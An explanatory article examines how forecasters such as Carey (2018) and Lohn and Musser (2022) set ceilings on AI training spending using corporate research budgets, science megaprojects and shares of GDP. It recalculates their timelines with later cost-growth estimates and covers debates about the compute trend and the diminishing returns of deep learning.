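# Ceilings on AI training spending drawn from research budgets and megaproject shares of GDP

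## Why forecasters needed a limit on training costs

In AI forecasting, a spending ceiling is the most a forecaster assumes anyone would pay to train a single AI system. Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts tried to estimate this ceiling, usually from what companies and governments had spent on research and large national projects. Training costs were rising so fast that they seemed bound to reach any such ceiling within a few years, and several of these analysts concluded that the growth would soon have to stop.

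### Compute and what it costs

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training run sets those numbers. The computer passes examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps in one continuous run that can last for months. The steps consist of additions and multiplications. Researchers call the total the compute of the run and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

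Because the totals are so large, forecasters often measure them in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second sustained for a day, or roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Lohn and Musser (2022) write in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a standard laptop would need about a year to perform that many. Training GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days.

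There are two ways to estimate how much computation a training run used, and OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an earlier analysis with almost the same title, applies both to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. The first is to count the arithmetic operations. One image required about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Each pair is two operations, and training triples the work because it also passes the error back through the network. Multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the collection gives about 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days. The second is to start from the hardware. Two graphics chips (GPUs) ran for between five and six days, and OpenAI assumed that they reached a third of their theoretical speed. That gives 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days, close to the first estimate.

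To turn compute into money one needs price-performance, the amount of compute that a dollar buys:

cost of a training run = compute ÷ price-performance

Lohn and Musser based their estimate on the rental price of Google's AI chips, since cloud prices already include the building, cooling and maintenance staff. At about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, training GPT-3 would cost around $1.65 million. That assumes the chips always run at full speed, which they never do, and Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the true cost. Both figures cover only computing. Salaries and data are extra, and the trial runs before the final one usually are too.

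### The 2018 compute trend

For its 2018 analysis OpenAI collected training runs that were fairly well known, that had used a lot of compute for their time and that came with enough published detail to allow an estimate. Compute in the largest runs had grown exponentially since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (The first version of the post gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, recorded at the time, and some early replies use that number.)

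The series runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the program with which Google's DeepMind mastered the board game Go in 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days of training compute, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is a little over eighteen doublings in about five years. Moore's law, the rule that a chip's computing power doubles every two years, would have yielded a sevenfold increase over the same period.

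OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right only to within a factor of two or three, but a threefold error at one end of the series would change the total of eighteen doublings by fewer than two. The small sample is a bigger worry, because the trend rested on 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems and found slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months for most systems since 2010 and about every ten months for the very largest.

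The cause of the growth matters more for cost than its exact speed. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the runs in OpenAI's sample used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used ten to a hundred. After that, new training methods and faster connections between chips let researchers spread one run over far more hardware. Better chips helped, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and "being willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". Growth from better chips can continue on a flat budget, but this growth came mainly from buying or renting more chips.

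### Why spending had to rise almost as fast

Two estimates indicated how much of a tenfold yearly increase cheaper computing could have offset. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reported that the compute a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. For recent hardware, AI Impacts found slower growth, tenfold in 10 to 16 years, with 12 years on one benchmark. The two series do not measure quite the same thing, which may explain part of the gap. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used them as the optimistic and pessimistic cases, respectively.

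If price-performance improves tenfold in four years, a dollar buys 1.8 times as much compute each year as the year before. If it takes twelve years, the yearly factor is 1.2. Compute grows tenfold each year, so spending has to grow by a factor of 10 ÷ 1.8, or about 5.6, each year in the first case and 10 ÷ 1.2, or about 8.3, in the second. At those rates, spending rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.3 years, close to the 1.1 to 1.4 years that Carey gave. Starting from $10 million, Carey's rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the trend would run as follows.

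| Years on the trend | Compute, relative to the start | Cost if price-performance improves tenfold in 4 years | Cost if it takes 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | 10 | $56 million | $83 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | $1.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 5 | 100,000 | $56 billion | $380 billion |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | $1.8 trillion | $26 trillion |

The gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, the value of everything the country produces in a year, was about $20 trillion in 2018. In the pessimistic column, a single training run costs more than that by the seventh year.

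Cheaper computing would do little to slow the rise in training costs if the compute used kept growing tenfold every year. Chips did improve, at a pace within the range that forecasters had assumed. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that performance per dollar grew tenfold in about eight years for GPUs in general and about seven for those used in machine learning. For chips bought between 2023 and 2025, it estimated a rise of about 49% a year, which is tenfold in just under six years. Lohn and Musser compared a future in which prices stood still with one in which compute per dollar doubled every two years, and found that the date at which training costs would equal US GDP moved by less than a year. Even a sudden breakthrough that made chips ten times cheaper would delay that date by only a little over a year, since costs take that long to grow tenfold.

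### What a limit does to a forecast

The trend therefore had to break, but it was unclear when. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run, but it did not name an amount. It observed that the hardware used for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds, and it thought the trend could last for several more years if there was enough economic incentive. At these rates, the cost would take six or seven years to grow from a few million dollars to a trillion. To estimate when within that period the trend would end, forecasters had to assume how much somebody would pay.

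Once spending reaches the chosen limit, it stays there or grows with the economy, and compute can then rise only as fast as price-performance does. Growth that took one year now takes four to twelve. This drastically changes AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, because many of them estimate when training runs will reach a given amount of compute. One of Carey's milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain through eighteen years of childhood. The median of the estimates Carey used was about 7 million petaFLOP/s-days, nearly 4,000 times what AlphaGo Zero took. Published estimates of the brain's computing needs differ by many orders of magnitude, so this is only an example. On the 2018 trend, the largest runs would reach the milestone in about three and a half years. If spending stayed at AlphaGo Zero's level, reaching it would take 14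 to 43 years.

The height of the ceiling also affects the forecast. If a milestone lies beyond the point where spending stops growing, raising the ceiling tenfold moves its forecast date four to twelve years earlier, because compute no longer has to become ten times cheaper first. Forecasters who agree about chips, algorithms and brains can therefore differ by a decade because of their assumptions about budgets.

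People drew opposite lessons from OpenAI's chart. A 2019 forum post, *On AI and Compute*, describes its author's first reaction, which was that powerful AI must be closer than it had looked because compute was growing so fast. Ben Garfinkel, then a colleague of Carey's at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if recent progress had required such huge increases in compute, then each increase had produced less progress than people thought, and the increases could not go on for long. Only the second point, that the increases could not go on for long, depends on a spending ceiling.

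Forecasters still link AI timelines to compute growth, but now use different measures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too. The paper uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending up to 2030 to estimate how much future milestones would be delayed. The delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher reliability.

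### The yardsticks and their units

Forecasters proposed three kinds of limit. Carey used the research budgets of the largest technology companies as the limit for private actors. Lohn and Musser used the cost of public science projects, such as the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, and the search for the Higgs boson. Both papers also used the cost of megaprojects as a share of GDP, chiefly the Apollo programme and, in Carey's case, the Manhattan Project.

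These yardsticks measure different kinds of spending, and it is easy to compare them by mistake. Suppose a company buys an AI chip for $40,000 and uses it for four years. Its capital expenditure is $40,000 in the first year and nothing afterwards, but its accounts spread that cost over the chip's life as depreciation of $10,000 a year. Electricity and upkeep, say $3,000 a year, are operating costs, which the company records as they arise. If the company uses the chip only for research, its research expense is $13,000 a year, which is the figure people usually mean by a research budget. A training run that uses the chip for three months accounts for $3,250 of that.

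American accounting rules work much like this. Companies expense research costs immediately, including equipment with no other future use. They record equipment that could later serve another purpose as an asset, and its depreciation counts as research expense while researchers use it, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025). Four years is a realistic equipment life for the period. Amazon moved its servers from a three-year to a four-year depreciation schedule in January 2020, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The biggest cloud companies now spread the cost of AI hardware over roughly five or six years, Fortune (2026) reported.

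These measures differ widely for a whole company. For 2025, Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists capital expenditure of $91.4 billion, depreciation of $21.1 billion and research expense of $61.1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, therefore spent about 50% more on long-lived assets than it recorded for research, and most of that spending will be recorded as expenses only in later years. Much of it will never count as research, because the data centres also run search, video and cloud services for customers.

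Shares of GDP also need care, because they can be calculated in different ways. A peak-year share divides a project's spending in its costliest year by that year's GDP. A cumulative share divides several years of spending by a single year's GDP. A project that cost 0.4% of GDP in each of three years therefore has a peak-year share of 0.4% and a cumulative share of about 1.2%.

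## The 2018 case for research budgets and national projects as limits

In July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its chart, Carey calculated that anyone could afford to stay on the trend for another 3.5 to 10 years at most, unless the economy changed drastically. The 3.5-year figure assumes that a technology company spends its entire research budget on one experiment. The 10-year figure assumes that the United States government spends as large a share of the economy as it once spent on the atomic bomb, and that chips are a thousand times cheaper than the usual rate of improvement would make them.

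### The calculation

The method takes three numbers: what the largest run costs today, the most that anyone would pay for one, and how fast the cost is rising. Since the cost multiplies by the same factor each year, it is easiest to count in tenfold steps:

years left = log<sub>10</sub>(ceiling ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases between today's cost and the ceiling. Going from $10 million to $10 billion, for example, takes three.

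Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years, or 1.03 tenfold steps a year. Cheaper chips offset 0.25 steps a year if price-performance improves tenfold in four years, and 0.08 if it takes twelve. Cost therefore rises by 0.78 to 0.95 steps a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey gave 1.1 to 1.4 years because a footnote mistakenly subtracts the chip improvement from 0.97 (years per step) instead of 1.03 (steps per year). This error makes the published forecasts for the two ceilings three to six months too long, and the ten-year outer limit about ten months too long.

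The starting cost is the roughest of the inputs. Carey assumed, from two estimates, that AlphaGo Zero had used about $10 million of computing, including preliminary experiments. The first estimate started from a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the hardware cost up to $35 million. DeepMind also used that hardware for other projects, so AlphaGo Zero's share was roughly $10 million to $30 million. The second estimate used the $6.50 an hour that Google charged outsiders for its AI chips. At that rate the final run would have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of its cloud prices. This put the final run at around $3 million and the whole experiment at between $3 million and $10 million.

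Other methods give lower estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) records that the $6.50 bought up to 180 trillion operations per second for an hour. At full speed, AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days would cost $1.6 million to rent, or about $5 million at a third of full speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the final training run cost $1.5 million. Starting from $1.5 million instead of $10 million adds 0.8 steps, so an almost sevenfold error in the cost moves the end of the trend by only about a year.

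Carey set the private ceiling at $20 billion, roughly the 2017 research budgets of the two largest spenders, Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion). Carey supposed that the government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on a single AI experiment. The precedents were the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 1% of GDP (actually a cumulative share), and NASA during the Apollo Moon programme, at about 0.5% a year.

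| | Private ceiling, $20 billion | Government ceiling, $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold steps up from $10 million | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Years left, as Carey calculated them | 3.7 to 4.6 | 4.9 to 6.0 |
| Years left, with the slip corrected | 3.5 to 4.2 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Corrected dates, counting from October 2017 | April 2021 to January 2022 | May 2022 to April 2023 |
| Corrected dates, counting from July 2018 | January to autumn 2022 | January 2023 to January 2024 |

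Carey rounded the results to 3.5 to 4.5 years and 5 to 6 years and gave no calendar dates. The table has two sets of dates because it isn't obvious when to start counting. The $10 million was the cost of a system that DeepMind (2017) announced on 18 October 2017, nine months before the post. Counting from the announcement makes more sense, since that is when the largest known run cost that much. In March 2019, *On AI and Compute* counted from the announcement and concluded that companies the size of Google and Amazon could keep up for only about another two and a half years, until the autumn of 2021.

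The ten-year figure includes a further gain from better hardware. Carey considered the possibility that specialised chips would make compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the ordinary improvement. A thousandfold saving is three tenfold steps, which add 3.4 to 4.2 years at Carey's rates. Adding this to the longest government case gives 10.2 years, so the trend would end in 2028. With the slip corrected, the total is 9.3 years, so the trend would end in late 2027.

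### When the height of the ceiling matters

On the 2018 trend, the choice of ceiling makes surprisingly little difference, because training costs grow tenfold every 13 to 15 months. Raising the ceiling from $20 billion to $2 trillion would postpone the end of the growth by little more than two and a half years, even if chips improved quickly. The argument looked so strong in 2018 because one could dispute Amazon's budget or the cost of the atomic bomb and still conclude that the growth had to stop in the early or middle 2020s.

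The same formula gives very different results if costs rise more slowly, as later estimates suggest they did. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth of about 3.1-fold a year across 124 notable systems from 2009 to 2022, but only about 1.6-fold for the large-scale systems since late 2015. The last figure is very uncertain, because anything from 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year fits the data. The table applies each rate to Carey's $10 million starting cost and two ceilings.

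| Yearly growth in the cost of a run | Years per tenfold rise | Years to $20 billion | Years to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9-fold (2018 trend, chips improve slowly) | 1.05 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 6.1-fold (2018 trend, chips improve quickly) | 1.28 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 3.1-fold (Epoch AI, all systems) | 2.0 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| 2.4-fold (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.6 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| 1.6-fold (Epoch AI, large-scale systems) | 5.0 | 16.5 | 21.5 |

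In the bottom row, the dates for a company and a government differ by five years. Epoch AI ran a similar calculation from a more recent starting point, its $3.27 million estimate of the training cost of Minerva, a 2022 Google language model. Costs would reach 1% of US GDP in 2032 at the faster of its two growth rates and in 2047 at the slower one.

Carey concluded that the trend in training costs could not last. If costs start to grow more slowly, the trend has ended and that conclusion is correct, even though nobody has spent anything close to $20 billion. But a slowdown undermines the further inference that spending would reach its limit in the early 2020s and then stop rising. Growth in the cost of the most expensive runs seems to have slowed almost at once. By Epoch AI's estimates, no run cost more than AlphaGo Zero's for about four years.

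### Five more years of growth

Carey described the figures as upper bounds. The trend could stop earlier, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than expected. It could last longer than a decade only if economic output began to grow tenfold or more every year. The only plausible cause of such growth would be enormous gains from some extremely powerful AI, and those gains would also justify the continuing investment.

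Carey connected spending with economic returns, but did not work out any case between a research project that must fit within an existing budget and an economy growing tenfold a year. A profitable AI product falls between the two. It can repay a large training run by earning more than the run and its other costs, without multiplying the world economy, and a company that expects this has a reason to spend beyond its usual research budget.

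On 26 June 2018, two weeks before the post appeared, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, gave a conflicting forecast to two subcommittees of the U.S. House of Representatives. He said that compute in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, and that OpenAI expected this "to continue for the next five years using only today's proven hardware technologies".

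Five years at that pace multiplies compute by about 145,000. Starting from $10 million, the largest run would cost about $80 billion in 2023 if chips improved quickly and about $550 billion if they improved slowly. Both figures far exceed Carey's ceiling for private organisations, and the higher one also exceeds the ceiling for a government. Carey called five years of such growth "a bold prediction", because private organisations would already have stopped keeping up by then and a government could continue for no more than another year.

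Brockman was more careful about dates in the written statement. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), Brockman gave the same doubling time and expected the trend to continue, but did not say for how long. Brockman wrote only that current methods allowed for "substantial increases in compute each year" over the next five years. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would surely count as substantial. If cost rose at that rate for five years, the largest run would cost about $800 million, a small fraction of Amazon's or Google's research budget. The claim that conflicts with the ceilings, that compute would keep doubling every 3.5 months for the next five years, appears only in the spoken version.

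Brockman and Carey were also looking at different constraints. Brockman's written testimony rests on the supply of hardware. OpenAI was following more than 45 startups building new AI computers, most of them with technology that needed no further breakthrough. Brockman did not discuss who would pay for all these computers, but he did suggest why someone might. He wrote that investment in AI research was growing rapidly because companies could turn advances into products so quickly, and that applications such as self-driving cars could add trillions of dollars to US GDP. This is a vague argument for an $80 billion training run, with no revenue forecast behind it, but it does address the incentive to invest, which a fixed research budget leaves out.

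### What an expensive trend implies about progress

Brockman told Congress that nobody could confidently rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while compute was growing this fast. In December 2018, Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, however, concluded from the same data that the increases in compute had produced less progress than people assumed and, as Carey had argued, would meet financial and physical limits within the decade. If compute was one of the main drivers of progress, as OpenAI supposed, Garfinkel argued that people should expect progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed, and should expect the progress made by then to be underwhelming.

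Garfinkel considered this roughly the default reading, because people read similar data in other fields the same way. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while the pace of new drugs has stayed about the same, and the industry treats that as a problem. Economists have drawn similarly gloomy conclusions about agriculture and chip manufacturing. Anyone who treats AI differently should give a clear reason.

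One possible reason is that some amount of compute may be enough to match the human brain. If the trend reaches that amount before the money runs out, poor returns up to that point don't matter much. Carey's milestones fit this argument, and the ceilings determine which of them are affordable. At the corrected rates, $20 billion would buy a run of 7 million to 42 million petaFLOP/s-days, depending on how fast chips improved. Simulating a brain through childhood takes about 7 million on the median estimate, so a company could just afford it. Carey also considered a learner as slow as AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of play, and simulating a brain for that long would take roughly 100 million petaFLOP/s-days. A $20 billion run would fall short of that, while a $200 billion run would have 90 million to 880 million.

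Garfinkel knew of the threshold argument and doubted it. The argument requires estimating the brain's needs without relying on recent AI progress, showing that compute will reach that level before its growth stops, and showing that having this much compute is nearly sufficient to train broadly capable systems quickly. He found it very difficult to make all three steps convincing. Even if they were convincing, OpenAI's chart would change only when the threshold would be reached, perhaps from ten years away to five. It would provide little evidence about whether crossing the threshold produces AGI.

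*On AI and Compute* replied with a simple identity, capability = compute × algorithms. If compute was much larger than people thought, their estimate of at least one of the other terms has to change. Garfinkel in effect held capability fixed and concluded that the algorithms were worse than people had thought. The paper argued that nobody could measure capability precisely enough to hold it fixed, so part of the explanation might be that the systems were more capable than they looked. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't address the second half of the argument, that growth on this scale cannot last. A slower trend weakens both halves. If compute grew less than OpenAI's 15 systems suggested, each increase produced more progress than Garfinkel supposed, and there was more time before the budgets ran out.

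### From a whole research budget to one run

The private ceiling depends on Carey's assumption, made in a single sentence, that Google or Amazon might spend as much on one experiment as it spent on all research in a year. This is very generous, because a research budget pays for salaries as well as computers, and for every product the company is developing. *On AI and Compute* noted that if total budgets stayed roughly constant, a larger AI project would have to displace other research, which companies would be reluctant to allow.

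Even a company that worked on nothing but one model could not put all the money into computing. For four large language models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost. Taking that off $20 billion leaves $10 billion to $14 billion. The final run gets less still, because experiments and failed attempts use compute too: over the whole of development, they estimated, a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much as its final run. At OpenAI in 2024, according to Epoch AI, most of the spending on compute went to experiments and not to the final training of the models it released. (Carey's $10 million already included preliminary experiments, so like is compared with like there.)

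If a company would spend no more than a tenth of its research budget on one experiment, the ceiling falls to $2 billion and the trend ends 13 to 15 months sooner, after about two and a half to three years. The change is modest because the 2018 trend is so steep.

Buying the hardware is a bigger difficulty. The $10 million for AlphaGo Zero covered only a share of the hardware's value, but someone has to buy all of the hardware before the run can start. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, cost $800 million to acquire, against $40 million for the run itself. At the same ratio, a $20 billion run would need $400 billion of hardware. A company that could spend only $20 billion on hardware would be limited to a run costing about $1 billion, which the 2018 trend would reach in two to two and a half years.

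The ceiling is too strict in another respect, because it holds budgets at their 2017 level while the cost of a run multiplies thousands of times. *On AI and Compute* pointed out in 2019 that Amazon and Google were already raising their research budgets. If the budget grows, the number of years until costs reach it is the number of tenfold steps between them divided by the yearly growth of costs minus that of the budget, both measured in tenfold steps. Research spending at Google's parent company rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $61.1 billion in 2025, which is about 18% or 0.07 tenfold steps a year. Growth at that rate gives the private sector only three to five extra months on the 2018 trend, but two extra years if costs grow 2.4-fold a year.

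The government ceiling has the same two faults. The Manhattan and Apollo money paid for entire programmes, including factories, launch sites and staff, but Carey allowed a comparable sum for a single experiment. The United States had also spent more than 1% of GDP on a technology. According to a footnote in the post, it spent around 4.5% of GDP on nuclear weapons for several years after the war. At that level, the ceiling would be $900 billion and the trend could continue for another eight to ten months.

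A company can also buy computers with money from outside its research budget. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, most neural-network computing already went to running finished models for users, not to training new ones. Companies could therefore repurpose those chips for training, or buy far more chips than research alone would justify, since the research budget would not have to cover the full price of chips that also serve paying customers.

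## The 2022 case that training costs would soon exceed public science budgets

Carey's figures, with the slip corrected, imply that training costs on the 2018 trend would have exceeded the research budgets of Amazon and Google between April 2021 and autumn 2022. Lohn and Musser published *AI and Compute* in January 2022. They kept OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, but compared the cost of a training run with what governments had paid for large science projects. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

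### The price of staying on the trend

The cost model extends the 2018 trend and multiplies the projected compute by a fixed price of $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, the charge for about 57 hours on Google's TPU v3 chip at its top advertised speed. On that trend, the largest model in May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, would have used about 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days and cost $9.4 million. The largest model at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOP/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

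No such model existed, and GPT-3 had been about eight months behind the trend. In 2021 Nvidia researchers estimated that training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) would take 42,000 petaFLOP/s-days. Lohn and Musser put the cost at $19.2 million and noted that such a model would have been a year behind the trend if released in October 2021. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), had already argued that the trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI described it. By its count, compute in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years.

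The first column of dates in the table shows when Lohn and Musser expected training costs to overtake each comparison figure. The next column applies the same growth to the $19.2 million model. The last also starts from that model but uses the 2.4-fold yearly cost growth that Cottier and colleagues later measured.

| Comparison | Cost | Lohn and Musser's date | Same growth, from $19.2 million in October 2021 | Growth of 2.4-fold a year, from the same start |
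|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 | November 2023 | 2027 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 | June 2024 | 2029 |
| One year of the Apollo programme | $450 billion | October 2024 | November 2025 | 2033 |
| US GDP, growing 3% a year | $26 trillion in 2026 | June 2026 | July 2027 | 2038 |

Starting from a realistic model delays every date by only 13 months, but slower growth delays the Higgs comparison by six years and the GDP comparison by twelve.

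Other changes to the cost model have little effect on the dates. Developers seldom get more than 30% to 50% of a chip's advertised speed, so real runs cost two to three times the modelled amount, which brings each date forward by three to six months. The Apollo amount is based on a programme cost of 2.2% of GDP a year, over four times the share that Carey used. Using Carey's share would bring that date forward by about seven months.

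Lohn and Musser had reason to hold prices fixed. Cloud companies had barely changed what they charged for GPUs since 2017 (Amazon) or 2019 (Google), and Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 performed only 5% more standard calculations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Chips had become two to three times faster at training mainly by using less precise numbers, and a network can lose only so much precision. If compute per dollar instead doubles every four years, the GDP date moves from June to November 2026, and if it doubles every two, the date moves to May 2027. Even if it doubled every year, the trend would not last past the end of the decade.

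### From science budgets to a deadline

Lohn and Musser called it "highly unlikely" that anyone would spend a year of US GDP on one model, and wrote that even spending as much as the search for the Higgs boson cost "seems improbable in the near term". They inferred that the trend would break within two to three years. If it continued, a training run would cost as much as a year of the Apollo program 33 months after they published, close to the end of that range.

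As a claim about the trend, this is as safe as Carey's, because at that growth rate almost any limit would end the growth by about 2027. That argument hardly needs the science projects. They matter more for estimating how high spending can go once its growth has slowed, but they are weak evidence for that. Treating them as a ceiling assumes that the most governments have paid for a scientific result is also the most anyone would pay for an AI model. Lohn and Musser did not claim that spending would stop at $13 billion, and they expected the growth of compute to "slow rather than end abruptly".

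The Higgs figure also covers much more than a single experiment. It comes from Forbes, whose calculation International Business Times, in *Forbes: Finding The Higgs Boson Cost $13.25 Billion*, summarised in July 2012. Building the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator under the Swiss-French border, took ten years and about $4.75 billion, and running it had cost about $1 billion a year since 2008. Governments therefore never had to find $13.25 billion at once. A cloud customer would have to pay for a training run within months. On the other hand, no government expected to earn the money back by selling the Higgs boson, so the price of a particle accelerator says little about what a company would invest in a model that it can sell. (One company, Elon Musk's xAI, later needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of a single computing cluster, according to Epoch AI's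 *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, though that is the price of the machines and not of a run.)

Lohn and Musser were less pessimistic when they estimated the cost of specific future models instead of projecting the trend. They defined GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, as a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3, and estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought was "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". Large companies could afford it too. In 2017, Google had spent more than eight times that much on research, and Amazon more than eleven times.

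### Chips, data traffic and advice to governments

Lohn and Musser gave three reasons for a slowdown, one of which was cost. They wrote that the main obstacle was arguably data traffic between chips. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so developers have to split them across many. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021, occupied 280 GPUs. These GPUs have to exchange results constantly, and at large enough scales they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

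The remaining reason was the supply of chips. From Nvidia's sales, Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. This was probably a large overestimate, because they assumed that data-centre chips cost no more than ordinary ones. By the end of 2025, a model that followed the trend would need every chip in the world's data centres for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by one year. Neither argument depends on how much anyone is willing to pay, so a mistake about budgets would not affect them.

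The policy advice follows from all three. If nobody can keep multiplying compute, a government gains little by trying to outspend its rivals. Lohn and Musser so recommended that the United States invest in AI education and admit more foreign researchers. They wanted the National AI Research Resource, then a plan for public research computing, to teach researchers to write efficient algorithms as well as give them computing time. They also wanted the owners of large models to give vetted outsiders access to those models.

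By the 2022 paper's figures, better algorithms could not make up for a halt in compute growth. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, halving it every 15 or 16 months. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve more than five times as fast to match the previous combined pace of compute growth and algorithmic improvement.

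The end of the 2018 trend also isn't enough to justify the advice against outspending rivals. If growth in compute slowed from tenfold to threefold a year, the trend would be over, but a country or company that stopped buying computers would still fall behind by a factor of nine in two years. The case for outside access is stronger, since the need for it grows as the largest models get more expensive.

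CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the paper, repeated the advice in May 2023. *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, its announcement of a talk by Musser, cites a survey of more than 400 AI researchers and concludes that talent is probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. That is plausible, but the forecasts concern spending by the few companies that train the largest models. Most AI researchers do not train such models, so the survey is poor evidence about those companies.

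### The cost of each improvement

A different argument for a limit is based on how much performance the money buys. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much more computation deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, needs for each improvement in performance. In theory, computation rises with at least the fourth power of the improvement. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so making a system *k* times as accurate takes at least *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many examples. In the kind of network considered in the paper, the number of parameters has to grow in step with the number of examples. The computation needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it rises by at least *k*<sup>2</sup> × *k*<sup>2</sup>, or *k*<sup>4</sup>.

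They examined 1,058 papers and found a steeper relationship in practice. For ImageNet, a standard test in which programs identify the objects in photographs, computation had risen with about the ninth power of performance (the data fit anything from the seventh to the fourteenth). Halving the error rate therefore takes 2<sup>9</sup>, or about 500, times as much computation. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), a magazine article by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, gives an example with an even larger increase. NASNet-A, a 2018 program, made half as many errors as AlexNet but took more than 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware accounted for only a factor of six, and researchers had to get the rest by paying for more processors or more time.

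Thompson and colleagues projected that reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would raise the cost from about $1 million to $100 billion. They called progress along these lines economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. The $100 billion figure is less solid than the ninth-power result. An exponent of nine implies about 1,800 times as much computation, which would cost around $2 billion. The published figure requires an exponent of about fourteen, which they had found with a rougher measure based on the hardware each team used.

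In 2022, Thompson and colleagues revised the paper with data from about 1,500 papers. The best error rate had fallen to 9%, at a cost that was still about $1 million to the nearest power of ten. They now estimated that reaching 5% would cost about $1 billion, a hundredth of their estimate two years earlier. The drop makes the projections a poor guide to what a given level of performance will cost. It does not refute their argument, because they expected researchers to find cheaper methods or give up rather than pay the projected sums.

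This approach has an advantage over the comparison with science projects because it weighs the improvement against its cost. The 2021 article mentions a large European supermarket chain that abandoned a system for predicting what customers would buy because training and running it cost too much, even though it predicted markedly better than the old one. For most of their evidence, though, Thompson and colleagues measured improvement by error rate, which does not show how much a customer would pay for the improvement.

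*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) applied similar reasoning to language models. Lohn used OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems and assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. On the fitted curve, a $10 million model solves a problem 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. Developers who adapted GPT-4 without retraining it at a larger scale had already reached 94.4% on the full version of the test. Lohn argued that ingenuity was bringing larger gains than money.

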